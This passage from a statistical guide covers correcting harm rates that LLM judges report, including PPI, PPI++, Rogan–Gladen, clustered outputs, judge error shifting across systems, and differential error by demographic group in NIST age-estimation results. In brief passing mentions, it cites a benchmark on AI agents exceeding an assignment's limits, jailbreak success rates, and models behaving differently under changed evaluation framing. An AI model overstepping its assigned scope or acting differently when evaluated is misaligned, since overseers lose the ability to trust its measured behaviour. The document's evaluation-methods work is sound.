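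Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. To see how much this matters in practice, they simulated sets of 2,000 outputs with true rates from 10 to 90 percent. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each between 60 and 80 percent, and people labeled 1, 5 or 10 percent of the outputs. They ran each combination 1,000 times and calculated 90 percent confidence intervals.

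In the runs where sensitivity and specificity were equal, the uncorrected interval usually missed the true rate, while the intervals from every correction method contained it about 90 percent of the time or more. PPI++ and the efficient-influence-function estimator typically gave intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower than PPI's. When the judge was right only 60 percent of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as these two methods' intervals. Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when people had labeled only 1 percent of the outputs (about 20).

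A test on real votes from Chatbot Arena gave a similar ranking of the methods. It used three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a tenth of the votes as the audit sample. For a chatbot's win rate, PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be of much use.

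These simulations don't include harms as rare as 1 percent or judges with specificity as high as 99 percent. In the running example, which has both, the Rogan–Gladen interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the PPI++ interval. PPI++ is still the better choice when the audit sample is drawn at random from the outputs under test. Rogan–Gladen can also use an audit sample whose share of true cases differs from that of the outputs under test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

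All of these methods assume that the judge's labels don't depend on the audit labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a model and to correct it makes the errors look too small and the interval too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites a judge's prompt until it agrees with the audit sample creates the same problem and needs a fresh set of audit labels for the correction.

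Fitting a flexible correction to the audit labels also makes confidence intervals miss the true value too often. In simulations with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that 95 percent intervals covered the true value only 87 percent of the time. Cross-fitting, which splits the labels into parts and corrects each part with a model fitted to the others, raised this to 94 percent.

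### When the judge's error is only bounded

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't know a judge's error rates precisely but can put limits on them. Suppose the false positive rate in the example lies between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, and the sensitivity between 85 and 95 percent. Putting the extremes into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives corrected rates from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. This range doesn't include sampling error in the apparent rate, and it treats every combination of error rates within the limits as equally possible.

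*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with the data. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, considers only error rates within the limits and searches for the true rate (t), sensitivity (Se) and false positive rate that make the observed labels most probable. In the audit sample, for example, the probability that an output is a true case and flagged is t × Se. For outputs that only the judge has labeled, the probability of a flag is the apparent rate that the three values imply.

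The limits usually come from the audit sample. Shen and colleagues use 75 percent credible intervals, which are ranges that contain an error rate with 75 percent probability given the audit labels and no earlier information. For the sample of 600, these run from about 65 to 93 percent for sensitivity and from about 1.0 to 2.1 percent for the false positive rate. Without limits, the most probable values are a sensitivity of 85 percent, a false positive rate of 1.1 percent and a true rate of 1.11 percent. The first two are already within the limits, so the limits change nothing here. They matter when the search without them produces implausible error rates, which is more likely with few labels.

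Shen and colleagues tested the method on comments labeled for toxicity and chatbot answers labeled for safety. The method cut the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence cut the error by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

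If the limits are wrong, they bias the estimate. Collecting more data doesn't remove that bias, so an unconstrained method eventually does better. For rare harms, the limits on the false positive rate matter most. At a true rate of 1.1 percent, the theory in the paper implies that a small mistake in the assumed false positive rate causes about 88 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. The theory covers only fixed assumed values, not limits estimated from the same labels used in the search, though such limits worked well in the experiments.

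### When the correction breaks down

Every term in the Rogan–Gladen variance is divided by J², so the estimate becomes unstable as Youden's J approaches zero. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in specificity can move the corrected rate by about ten points. When J is zero, the apparent rate contains no information about the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example close to this limit. Mistral Large graded a smaller model, Gemma 3, on biology questions, and its J as a judge was only 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The Rogan–Gladen interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100 percent. PPI++ works better here because the best λ shrinks toward zero with J, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with their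 own intervals, and weakening the claim if J is low. A high J isn't sufficient for a rare harm, however. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.89, and its adjusted interval still includes zero.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the apparent rate is below the estimated false positive rate. If the judge in the example had flagged 80 outputs instead of 200, the corrected rate would be −0.2 percent. Evaluators usually replace negative estimates with zero, but a published zero looks like a finding that the system is harmless. The replacement also biases averages upward. For systems that produce no harm, about half of the estimates would fall below zero by chance, so changing those to zero makes the average positive. It is better to publish the negative estimate beside the interval.

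A negative estimate can also mean that the audit sample doesn't represent the outputs under test. Flor and colleagues suggest postponing the correction in that case until someone has checked whether the error rates apply. Sometimes the audit sample is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For the film catalog, the specificity estimate depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

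When a harm is rare, the audit sample may contain hardly any true cases. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a random sample of 600 will contain none more than half the time, and sensitivity then can't be estimated. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the data to see how much an estimate varies, doesn't help, because redrawing from 600 non-cases never produces a case. Even with less extreme rates, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no data contained the true value only 69 percent of the time with 15 items and 91 percent with 100. The Wilson interval, another small-sample formula for a single share, stayed close to 95 percent. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses model predictions to choose the items that people label, also reports that when labels are limited, intervals for rare events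 contain the true value far less often than they should.

A better audit design can avoid much of this problem. In the running example, people could label all 200 flagged outputs and 400 random unflagged ones, again 600 labels in total. If the judge's estimated error rates are right, the labelers would find about 101 true cases among the flagged outputs and most likely none among the 400. If they find none, the rule of three implies that at most about 0.75 percent of the 9,800 unflagged outputs, or about 73, are true cases. The true rate among these 10,000 outputs would therefore be between 1.0 and about 1.7 percent. The lower limit requires no statistical estimate because it counts only cases that people have identified.

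*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same logic to measure a model's accuracy. It groups answers by the model's stated confidence and has people check a random sample from each group. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as the groups differ in how often the answers are right. To measure a harm rate, an evaluator could group outputs by the judge's scores. The evaluator must then weight each group's harm rate by the group's share of all outputs, because the audit sample as a whole is no longer random.

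Published benchmarks differ in how much they rely on correction. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, reports corrected rates for the parts of the test where models write open answers. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result, together with a lower bound from violations that a program can verify. It includes the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis. *ScopeBench*'s approach is safer when the audit sample is small, especially if the lower bound alone is high enough to matter.

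### Outputs that come in clusters

The formulas so far treat the 10,000 outputs as independent. In practice, an evaluator may generate 20 answers to each of 500 prompts, or collect thousands of images that came from a few hundred users. The design effect measures how much the similarity of outputs from the same prompt or user increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intraclass correlation

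The intraclass correlation is 0 if outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than outputs from different prompts, and 1 if outputs from the same prompt all get the same label. With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 10,000 outputs provide about as much information as 3,450 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect formula to a benchmark whose questions fall into 14 subjects.

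In the running example, this would raise the margin of the corrected rate only from ±1.02 to ±1.10 points, because the outputs under test contribute little of the variance. Clustering in the audit sample has a much larger effect. If the 500 audited non-cases came from just 25 prompts and had the same correlation, the margin would grow to ±1.73 points. Auditors should therefore spread their labels over as many prompts or users as possible.

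The cluster bootstrap handles both kinds of clustering without a formula for the correlation:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the outputs of each prompt together, and include them twice if the prompt comes up twice.
2. Calculate the apparent rate in this new set.
3. Redraw the prompts of the audit sample in the same way, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity. If the audit sample and the test set share prompts, draw them together.
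4. Calculate the corrected rate, without cutting negative values to zero.
5. Repeat the process several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the 95 percent interval.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) resamples whole prompts 5,000 times because each prompt has four similar candidate answers. For images collected from a platform, the unit to resample is the user instead of the prompt. Resampling the audit sample is essential because it contributes most of the variance. *AuAu* resamples both its test tasks and its human-labeled data for this reason.

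In published examples, the effect of grouping on the interval ranges from modest to serious. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared 1,200 pairs of research ideas written by language models, in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27 percent but did not change the models' ranking.

The cluster bootstrap is less reliable when there are few clusters and harms are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 84 answers to each of 20 items to test whether changing how prompts were framed affected harmful answers differently in two models. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, while the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18, because some of the redrawn sets contained almost no variation in harmful answers. The paper treats the standard result as its main one. With only 20 items, neither p-value is very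 trustworthy, and an evaluator would need more items, since generating more answers per item would hardly help.

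## Do a judge's error rates carry over to new systems and comparisons?

An audit sample takes a lot of human labeling, so evaluators want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for new models. That works only if the judge makes the same mistakes equally often on the new outputs. A difference between the outputs in the audit sample and those under test is called distribution shift, and some kinds distort the results far more than others.

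### What reuse assumes

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the audit sample and the outputs being tested. They will be the same if, apart from random noise, the judge's label depends only on whether the output is a true case. If the judge also reacts to length, tone or format, its error rates can change when a new system writes differently.

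A stronger assumption is that audit and test outputs come from the same distribution. This holds when the evaluator draws the audit sample at random from the outputs under test, even if the judge reacts to length or tone. But it also requires the true rate of harm to be the same in both sets, so it fails when the audit sample comes from an older system with a higher or lower rate.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent on every system. An evaluator audited it on an old system with a true rate of 1 percent, and now tests a new system with a true rate of 5 percent. The judge flags 1.89 percent of the old outputs and 5.45 percent of the new ones. With unlimited data, the methods would give these estimates for the new system:

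| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|
| Human labels from the audit sample only | True rate | 1.0% |
| PPI | The judge's net overcount | 4.6% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | Share of true cases among flagged and among unflagged outputs | 2.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5.0% |

PPI++ was the most precise of these methods when the audit sample came from the outputs under test, but here its estimate is barely half the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation that held the true rate at 50 percent in the test data and varied it from 25 to 75 percent in the audit sample. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. However, their simulated judge had fixed error rates, so the result doesn't show whether real judges' error rates stay fixed.

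If the error rates change, the Rogan–Gladen correction fails too. Suppose the new system's true rate is still 1 percent, but the judge wrongly flags 3 percent of its harmless outputs instead of 1 percent. The judge flags 3.87 percent of all outputs, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 3.2 percent, more than three times the true rate.

A judge's error rates can change even when the evaluator uses exactly the same prompts. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use the term "transport failure" for cases where a new system answers in a different style and the judge is biased for or against that style. In the Chatbot Arena test by Chen and colleagues, the estimated J of GPT-5.2 as a judge ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 depending on which two chatbots it was comparing. Each estimate came from fewer than 50 human votes, so some of that spread is noise.

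Landesberg and Narayan recommend labeling a small sample from every new system and testing whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator should fit a new correction or decline to publish an absolute figure. They tried this on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 in place of human raters. A correction fitted to one system worked for three others but left the scores of a deliberately unhelpful one too high.

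A small sample can easily miss a change that matters for a rare harm. Suppose the evaluator labels 200 harmless outputs from the new system and treats six or more false flags as a warning that the false positive rate has risen. If the rate is still 1 percent, the check gives a false warning less than 2 percent of the time. But if the rate has tripled to 3 percent, the check misses the increase about 44 percent of the time.

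Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when the evaluator knows what the judge reacts to: estimate separate error rates for short and long outputs, for example, correct each group and then combine the results. (Error rates can also shift with the people an image depicts.)

Confidence intervals can also become less reliable on new data even when the estimates remain about as accurate. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fitted a conversion from judge scores to chatbot ratings on one collection of comparisons and applied it to two others. The average error of the ratings hardly changed. But intervals that should have contained the reference rating 90 percent of the time did so only 71 percent of the time on one new collection and 82 percent on the other, until the researchers recalculated the intervals' width with human labels from those collections.

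### Comparing two systems with one audit sample

Evaluators often want to know which of two systems is worse. If they apply the same estimated error rates to both, the false positive rate drops out of the comparison:

corrected difference = difference in apparent rates / J

Applying the same correction to both systems divides the difference between their measured rates by a positive number, so it can't change which system ranks higher. If the judge's errors have already put the systems in the wrong order, the correction makes the false difference between them larger.

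Fiedler derives the bias that results when an evaluator corrects system A with error rates measured on system B. With FPR for the false positive rate and t for A's true rate, it is

bias = [ t × (Se of A − Se of B) + (1 − t) × (FPR of A − FPR of B) ] / J of B

For a rare harm, false positives again matter most. If the true rate is 1 percent and J is 0.89, a false positive rate one percentage point higher on system A would more than double its corrected rate.

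Fiedler simulated comparisons in which the true difference was five percentage points. The judge's J was 0.3 on the first system and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the second. The shared correction became steadily more biased as the gap in J widened, and at the largest gap it was worse than no correction. Even when J differed by only 0.05, the shared correction's intervals contained the true difference too rarely unless J was high. With labels from both systems, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference close to the intended 95 percent of the time.

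The real-data test used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's errors only on Qwen's answers, as an evaluator might do if they already had labels for an older model. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

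| | Biology | Math | Engineering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 | +9.3 |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
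| J on Gemma, J on Qwen | 0.09, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.34, 0.45 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge had accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. The uncorrected difference of −12.7 points therefore already had the wrong sign, and dividing it by Qwen's J of 0.38 produced −33. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected difference also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at roughly three times the actual size.

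Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, each with a confidence interval: the judge's J on each system and the difference in J between systems. Both gave a clear warning in biology, where the interval for J on Gemma included zero and the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13. In math, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a statistically clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs, and passing them doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe.

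The engineering results suggest one reason the difference in J can miss a problem. The judge's specificity was about 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, with an interval that excluded zero, while its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These differences partly canceled in J, and the interval for the difference in J again included zero. For a rare harm, an evaluator should compare the false positive rates directly, because they cause nearly all of the bias.

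Each of these checks requires human labels from both systems, so the evaluator has to do much of the labeling that sharing error rates was meant to avoid. Once the evaluator has those labels, it is usually better to run PPI++ separately on each system.

### Judges on unfamiliar outputs

Fiedler's judges marked exam answers, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four published safety judges on harmful requests. It names three kinds of shift that the usual validation of these judges leaves out. Attack shift occurs because jailbreak prompts can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers a judge learned from. Model shift comes from differences in how systems write. Data shift comes from differences in subject matter, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

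The researchers collected answers to 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, from four open models under several prompting methods. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches of labels add up to 6,642.) The raters judged whether the model had complied with the request, so useless or false instructions could still count as harmful.

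On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges' results were close to the 50 percent accuracy of guessing. The accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45 percent, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests, to 58 percent, on those of a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which an answer counts as harmful wouldn't have helped much. For one judge, a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the prompting method.

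These figures cover only answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Human raters found 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, harmful. The selection removed most clear refusals, which judges usually get right, and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. "Coin flip" therefore describes judges on a difficult subset, and their specificity on all answers would be much higher. The differences between models are still a good reason not to assume that error rates carry over.

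Judge errors can change reported rates substantially. Researchers often count a request as a successful jailbreak if the judge flags any of many answers. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, 100 harmless answers have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one flag. In one comparison, the jailbreak method with the highest reported success rate fell to the lowest after researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method. This adjustment corrects for false flags but not for cases the judge missed, and precision measured for one method can't correct another method's rate.

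The paper also includes a subset of 41 requests on which the judges did better, averaging 70 percent accuracy. An evaluator who switches to those requests gets more reliable labels but no longer measures the harms that judges find hard to recognize, even though the legal category still includes them.

### Error rates that don't fit the results

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium behind *AILuminate*, shows the consequences of a mismatched audit sample. An ensemble of language models judged answers from eight open models across eleven kinds of harm. The ensemble flagged 11.08 percent of answers to plain requests and 18.65 percent of answers to jailbreak prompts.

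Maple and colleagues also publish the judge's error rates. It passed 16.4 percent of the violating answers as non-violating and flagged 37.9 percent of the non-violating ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 83.6 percent, its specificity 62.1 percent and its J 0.457. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives

plain requests: (0.1108 − 0.379) / 0.457 ≈ −59 percent

jailbreak prompts: (0.1865 − 0.379) / 0.457 ≈ −42 percent

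With a false positive rate of 37.9 percent, the judge would flag about that share of answers even if none were violating. Both apparent rates are lower, so these error rates can't describe how the judge performed on the benchmark. If the judge flagged violating answers at least as often as harmless ones, its false positive rate on the jailbreak answers was at most 18.65 percent.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The audit sample contained 859 answers, and if half of them were non-violating, the usual margin of error on the 37.9 percent would be about ±4.6 points. The real margin is wider because the answers came from only 15 original requests, but it would have to be several times wider to account for the gap.

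Labeling mistakes alone can't explain the low flag rate in the benchmark either. Nine people labeled the first 40 answers but only one person labeled the rest, so some of the "false" flags may have been correct. But the published error rates imply that the judge flagged between 37.9 and 83.6 percent of the audit sample, even if some labels were wrong. It flagged far fewer answers in the benchmark, so either the answers or the judging procedure must have differed.

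The audit sample covered 12 systems and only jailbreak prompts, while the benchmark covered eight systems and 264 original requests, with plain prompts as well as jailbreaks. A difference in the proportion of clear refusals may matter most. The judge checks for refusals first and scores them as safe, so it probably makes few mistakes on them. If 70 percent of the harmless answers were refusals with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and the rest had a rate of 37.9 percent, the overall rate would be about 12 percent. Maple and colleagues don't report how many refusals either set contained, so this explanation is a guess. The published error rates might also come from a different version of the judge or from only some of its steps.

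Without error rates for the benchmark answers, nobody can correct the 11.08 and 18.65 percent rates, and the increase between them is also uncertain. If both sets of answers had the published J, the true increase would be about 17 percentage points instead of 7.6. If the judge made more false flags on jailbreak answers, which Maple and colleagues describe as harder to assess, there might be no true increase. They warn against reading the absolute rates as precise, and withhold each system's results for individual harms because they can't yet give meaningful margins of error.

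### Does grading against a reference system cancel the errors?

Maple and colleagues reply that the judge is still stable enough for relative grades. The benchmark divides each system's apparent rate by that of a fixed reference system, which is meant to cancel out errors common to all systems. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires an apparent rate of at most 0.1 percent.

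A judge's errors cancel only in part when two systems are compared, even if its error rates are the same on both. Missed cases alone would not change the ratio of the two apparent rates, because the judge misses the same share on each system, but false flags add to both the numerator and the denominator and pull the ratio toward 1. Subtracting one apparent rate from the other cancels the judge's false-positive rate but leaves the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The order of the systems is correct, apart from sampling noise, as long as J is positive.

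In the following example, the judge has a sensitivity of 84 percent on every system. Its false positive rate is 5 percent on all of them except C, whose long answers raise it to 10 percent.

| System | True rate | Apparent rate | True ratio | Apparent ratio | Deserved grade | Awarded grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 6.6% | 1 | 1 | Good | Good |
| A | 0% | 5.0% | 0 | 0.76 | Excellent | Good |
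| B | 8% | 11.3% | 4 | 1.72 | Poor | Fair |
| C | 2% | 11.5% | 1 | 1.74 | Good | Fair |

System A never produces a violation but gets the same grade as the reference. System C is no worse than the reference, yet it ranks below B, which violates the rules four times as often. The error on C is more serious because it changes the ranking. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that relative grading doesn't correct for errors that vary with the length and format of an answer. Fiedler's biology results are a real example of such errors reversing a comparison.

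Relative grading works well when false flags are rare compared with true cases and the judge's sensitivity is similar on every system. Legally defined harms are often too rare to meet the first condition.

Even a correct ratio between two systems' rates doesn't give either system's absolute rate. A system that produces illegal images twice as often as the reference might produce 20 per million or 20,000 per million. If a legal question depends on how many such images there were, people have to label some of the reference system's outputs to establish its true rate. Multiplying that rate by the apparent ratio doesn't give a reliable figure for the other systems. In the table, it would put system B at 3.4 percent instead of its true 8 percent, so people have to label a sample of B's outputs too.

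## What happens when a judge errs more often for some groups of people?

A judge's error rates can vary within one test set as well as between systems. The judge might wrongly flag harmless images of women more often than harmless images of men, or miss a larger share of minors from one region than from another. Differential error means sensitivity or specificity depends on the group of people, or the kind of content, in the output. An overall error rate averages over the groups, so it holds only for the mix of groups in the audit sample.

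### One formula for each group

Each group g has its own true rate, sensitivity and specificity, and therefore its own apparent rate:

a_g = Se_g × t_g + (1 − Sp_g) × (1 − t_g)

The overall apparent rate weights these by w_g, each group's share of the outputs:

a = Σ w_g × a_g

Suppose two groups have the same true rate, 1 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.99 for group A and 0.96 for group B.

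group A: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 1.9 percent

group B: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 ≈ 4.9 percent

About 48 percent of the flags in group A are correct, compared with 19 percent in group B. Someone who saw only the apparent rates would think the system harms group B two and a half times as often as group A.

The overall rate now depends on who is in the test set. If group B's share rises from 20 to 60 percent, the apparent rate rises from about 2.5 to 3.7 percent, although the system's behavior has not changed. This composition effect could occur because a product becomes popular in a new country or because an evaluator rewrites the prompts.

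Correcting with a single pair of error rates doesn't solve the problem. In an audit sample with the original mix, the false positive rate is 1.6 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4). The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives the correct 1.0 percent for the first test set but 2.3 percent for the second. Applying the same pooled error rates to each group separately gives 0.3 percent for group A and 3.7 percent for group B, so the correction widens the false difference between the groups in the raw figures.

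### The person depicted, the speaker and the target

In an image, the group that matters is usually that of the person depicted. Text can involve two groups, the speaker's and the target's, and a judge can be skewed on either. It might flag a harmless post because the speaker uses a dialect that it associates with offensive language. Or it might flag a harmless post because the post names a minority that abusive posts often attack. An evaluator who compares error rates only by dialect won't find the second problem. (When an AI system writes the text, the "speaker" is whoever's language the system continues, translates or imitates.)

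None of the offenses discussed earlier depends on the speaker's dialect, so a difference in error rates by dialect has no legal justification. Differences by targeted group are more complicated because laws protect some groups and not others. If a judge flags posts for mocking disabled people, a group that the European code of conduct doesn't list, the skew comes from the judge's definition, and more balanced training data wouldn't remove it.

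### Age estimates by sex and region of birth

Face age estimation offers the best evidence on differential error, because NIST knows the real ages of the people in its photographs. In the August 2025 tables, Hanaoka and colleagues report the share of people aged 14 to 17 whom each of 33 algorithms estimated to be 25 or older. A judge that counts minors by estimated age would miss these people at any cut-off up to 25. At a cut-off of 18, it would also miss minors whose estimated age is between 18 and 25.

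Thirty of the 33 algorithms put a larger share of the girls than of the boys at 25 or older. Yoti's newest algorithm did so for 5.6 percent of the girls and 0.8 percent of the boys. The three exceptions, two from Neurotechnology and one from Daon, made this error more often for boys.

The mix of ages within a group also affects these figures. One of ROC's algorithms estimated that 2 percent of 14-year-olds and 10 percent of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, so a group with more 17-year-olds looks harder to classify. Hanaoka and colleagues warn about this imbalance and publish results for single ages. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds that each of four algorithms estimated to be 25 or older, by sex and region of birth.

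| Algorithm | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idemia 002 | 7% | 1.3% | 3% | 3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 22% | 1.4% | 2% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Dermalog 002 | 14% | 29% | 31% | 5% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 64% | 24% | 12% | 84% | 36% | 6% |

Among these six groups, Innovatrics has its highest error rate for West African girls, Dermalog for East European girls and Neurotechnology for West African boys. The pattern can also change between versions from the same company. Neurotechnology's next algorithm put only 10 percent of West African boys at 25 or older, but 37 percent of East Asian boys. An evaluator therefore needs error rates by group for the exact version in use.

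NIST uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to summarize how much error rates vary between regions. A lower value means more equal rates, but not necessarily low ones. For 17-year-old boys, an algorithm from Hangzhuo AIlu has a low Gini of 0.15, although its rates run from 34 percent for East Asia to 68 percent for South Asia. Regula's algorithm has a high Gini of 0.66, but its rates all lie between 0 and 3 percent. The distortion of a harm rate depends on the absolute differences between error rates, so Regula's algorithm would distort it far less.

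NIST used region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States and France, because being born there is weak evidence of ancestry. They chose not to measure skin tone. The usual scale, the Fitzpatrick skin type, describes how skin reacts to the sun and is hard to determine from a photograph because of lighting and camera settings. Skin tone is also only one of many facial features that an algorithm might use. Evaluators therefore can't use these results to determine whether an estimator does worse because of darker skin itself.

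In *FATE*, a presentation of the NIST results, Hanaoka (2025) reported that age estimation was easiest for East European men, with a mean absolute error of 1.8 years, and hardest for East African women, with 3.3 years. In February 2026, a new ROC algorithm reached an error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By May, Biometric Update was reporting that demographic gaps had narrowed among the newest algorithms.

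A difference between the sexes remained in Entrust's newer Onfido algorithm, which had a false negative rate of 6.0 percent for women and 12.8 percent for men. In NIST's terms, a false negative is an adult who appears to be below the age limit, so a judge counting minors would wrongly flag that person. This algorithm would therefore wrongly flag men about twice as often as women, while most of the 2025 algorithms missed girls more often than boys. Both results would make sense if estimators tend to overestimate the ages of women and girls, though the results come from different algorithms and Biometric Update doesn't give the age limit used for Onfido.

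### A one-year bias at the eighteenth birthday

Near a legal age threshold, the direction of the error matters more than its average size. The table extends the earlier example of 20- and 16-year-olds with a cut-off of 18 by adding two groups with the same real ages. On average, the estimator guesses a year too young for one group and a year too old for the other.

| Average bias | 20-year-olds flagged, of 1,000 | 16-year-olds flagged, of 20 | Apparent rate | Mean absolute error |
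|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One year too young | 369 | 17 | 38% | 2.5 years |
| None | 252 | 15 | 26% | 2.4 years |
| One year too old | 159 | 13 | 17% | 2.5 years |

All three groups have a true rate of 2 percent. In the group that looks younger, adults misclassified as minors inflate the count. In the group that looks older, the estimator misses more than a third of the minors, and the lower apparent rate could be mistaken for evidence that the system is safer. The two biased groups have the same mean absolute error, so comparing them on that measure would show no difference. Hanaoka also warns that the errors can be asymmetric. An evaluator needs the signed error for each group or, better, the share of adults in each group whom the estimator places below 18.

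Whether it is worse to estimate someone's age too high or too low depends on how people use the estimate. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) discusses a May 2026 UK Home Office guide on using facial age estimation in initial decisions about people who arrive in the country and say they are children. In those decisions, an estimate that is too high could lead officials to treat a child as an adult. In a published count of sexual images of minors, the same error removes a real case from the total.

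US law goes by apparent age for wholly synthetic figures. If viewers, like the judge, tend to see adults of a particular group as younger than they are, flagging a synthetic figure from that group as a minor may be right, even though the same flag would be wrong for a photograph of a real adult. Labelers can share this tendency, so for real people, apparent-age labels like those of Kireev and colleagues could hide the judge's bias.

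### Sexual-content classifiers

Some classifiers of sexual content have categories that fit women's clothing more often than men's. *Large image datasets*, a critical study of image collections from 2020, used one such classifier to score the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. It added up the classifier's probabilities for the classes "hentai", "porn" and "sexy". The bikini category averaged 0.859, and the highest-scoring categories were dominated by young women. An ordinary photograph of a woman in a bikini doesn't show sexually explicit conduct, so a judge with a "sexy" class can produce many false flags under section 2256, mostly on women.

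*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) measured false flags more directly by running three classifiers on artistic nudes from the WikiArt collection and counting any "unsafe" label as a false positive. Two of the three had significantly higher false positive rates for images of women than for images of men. The study also found that censored artworks were no more explicit than uncensored ones, but tended to place the body in the center with fewer objects around it. If artists more often painted women that way, composition could explain part of the gap.

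A difference in flag rates between groups doesn't by itself show that a detector errs more often for one of them. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applied a standard detector to images from text-to-image models and compared how often it flagged women and men of different races. The aim was to check whether the models tend to show women with more skin exposed, so a higher flag rate for women could reflect the models' output, the detector's mistakes, or both.

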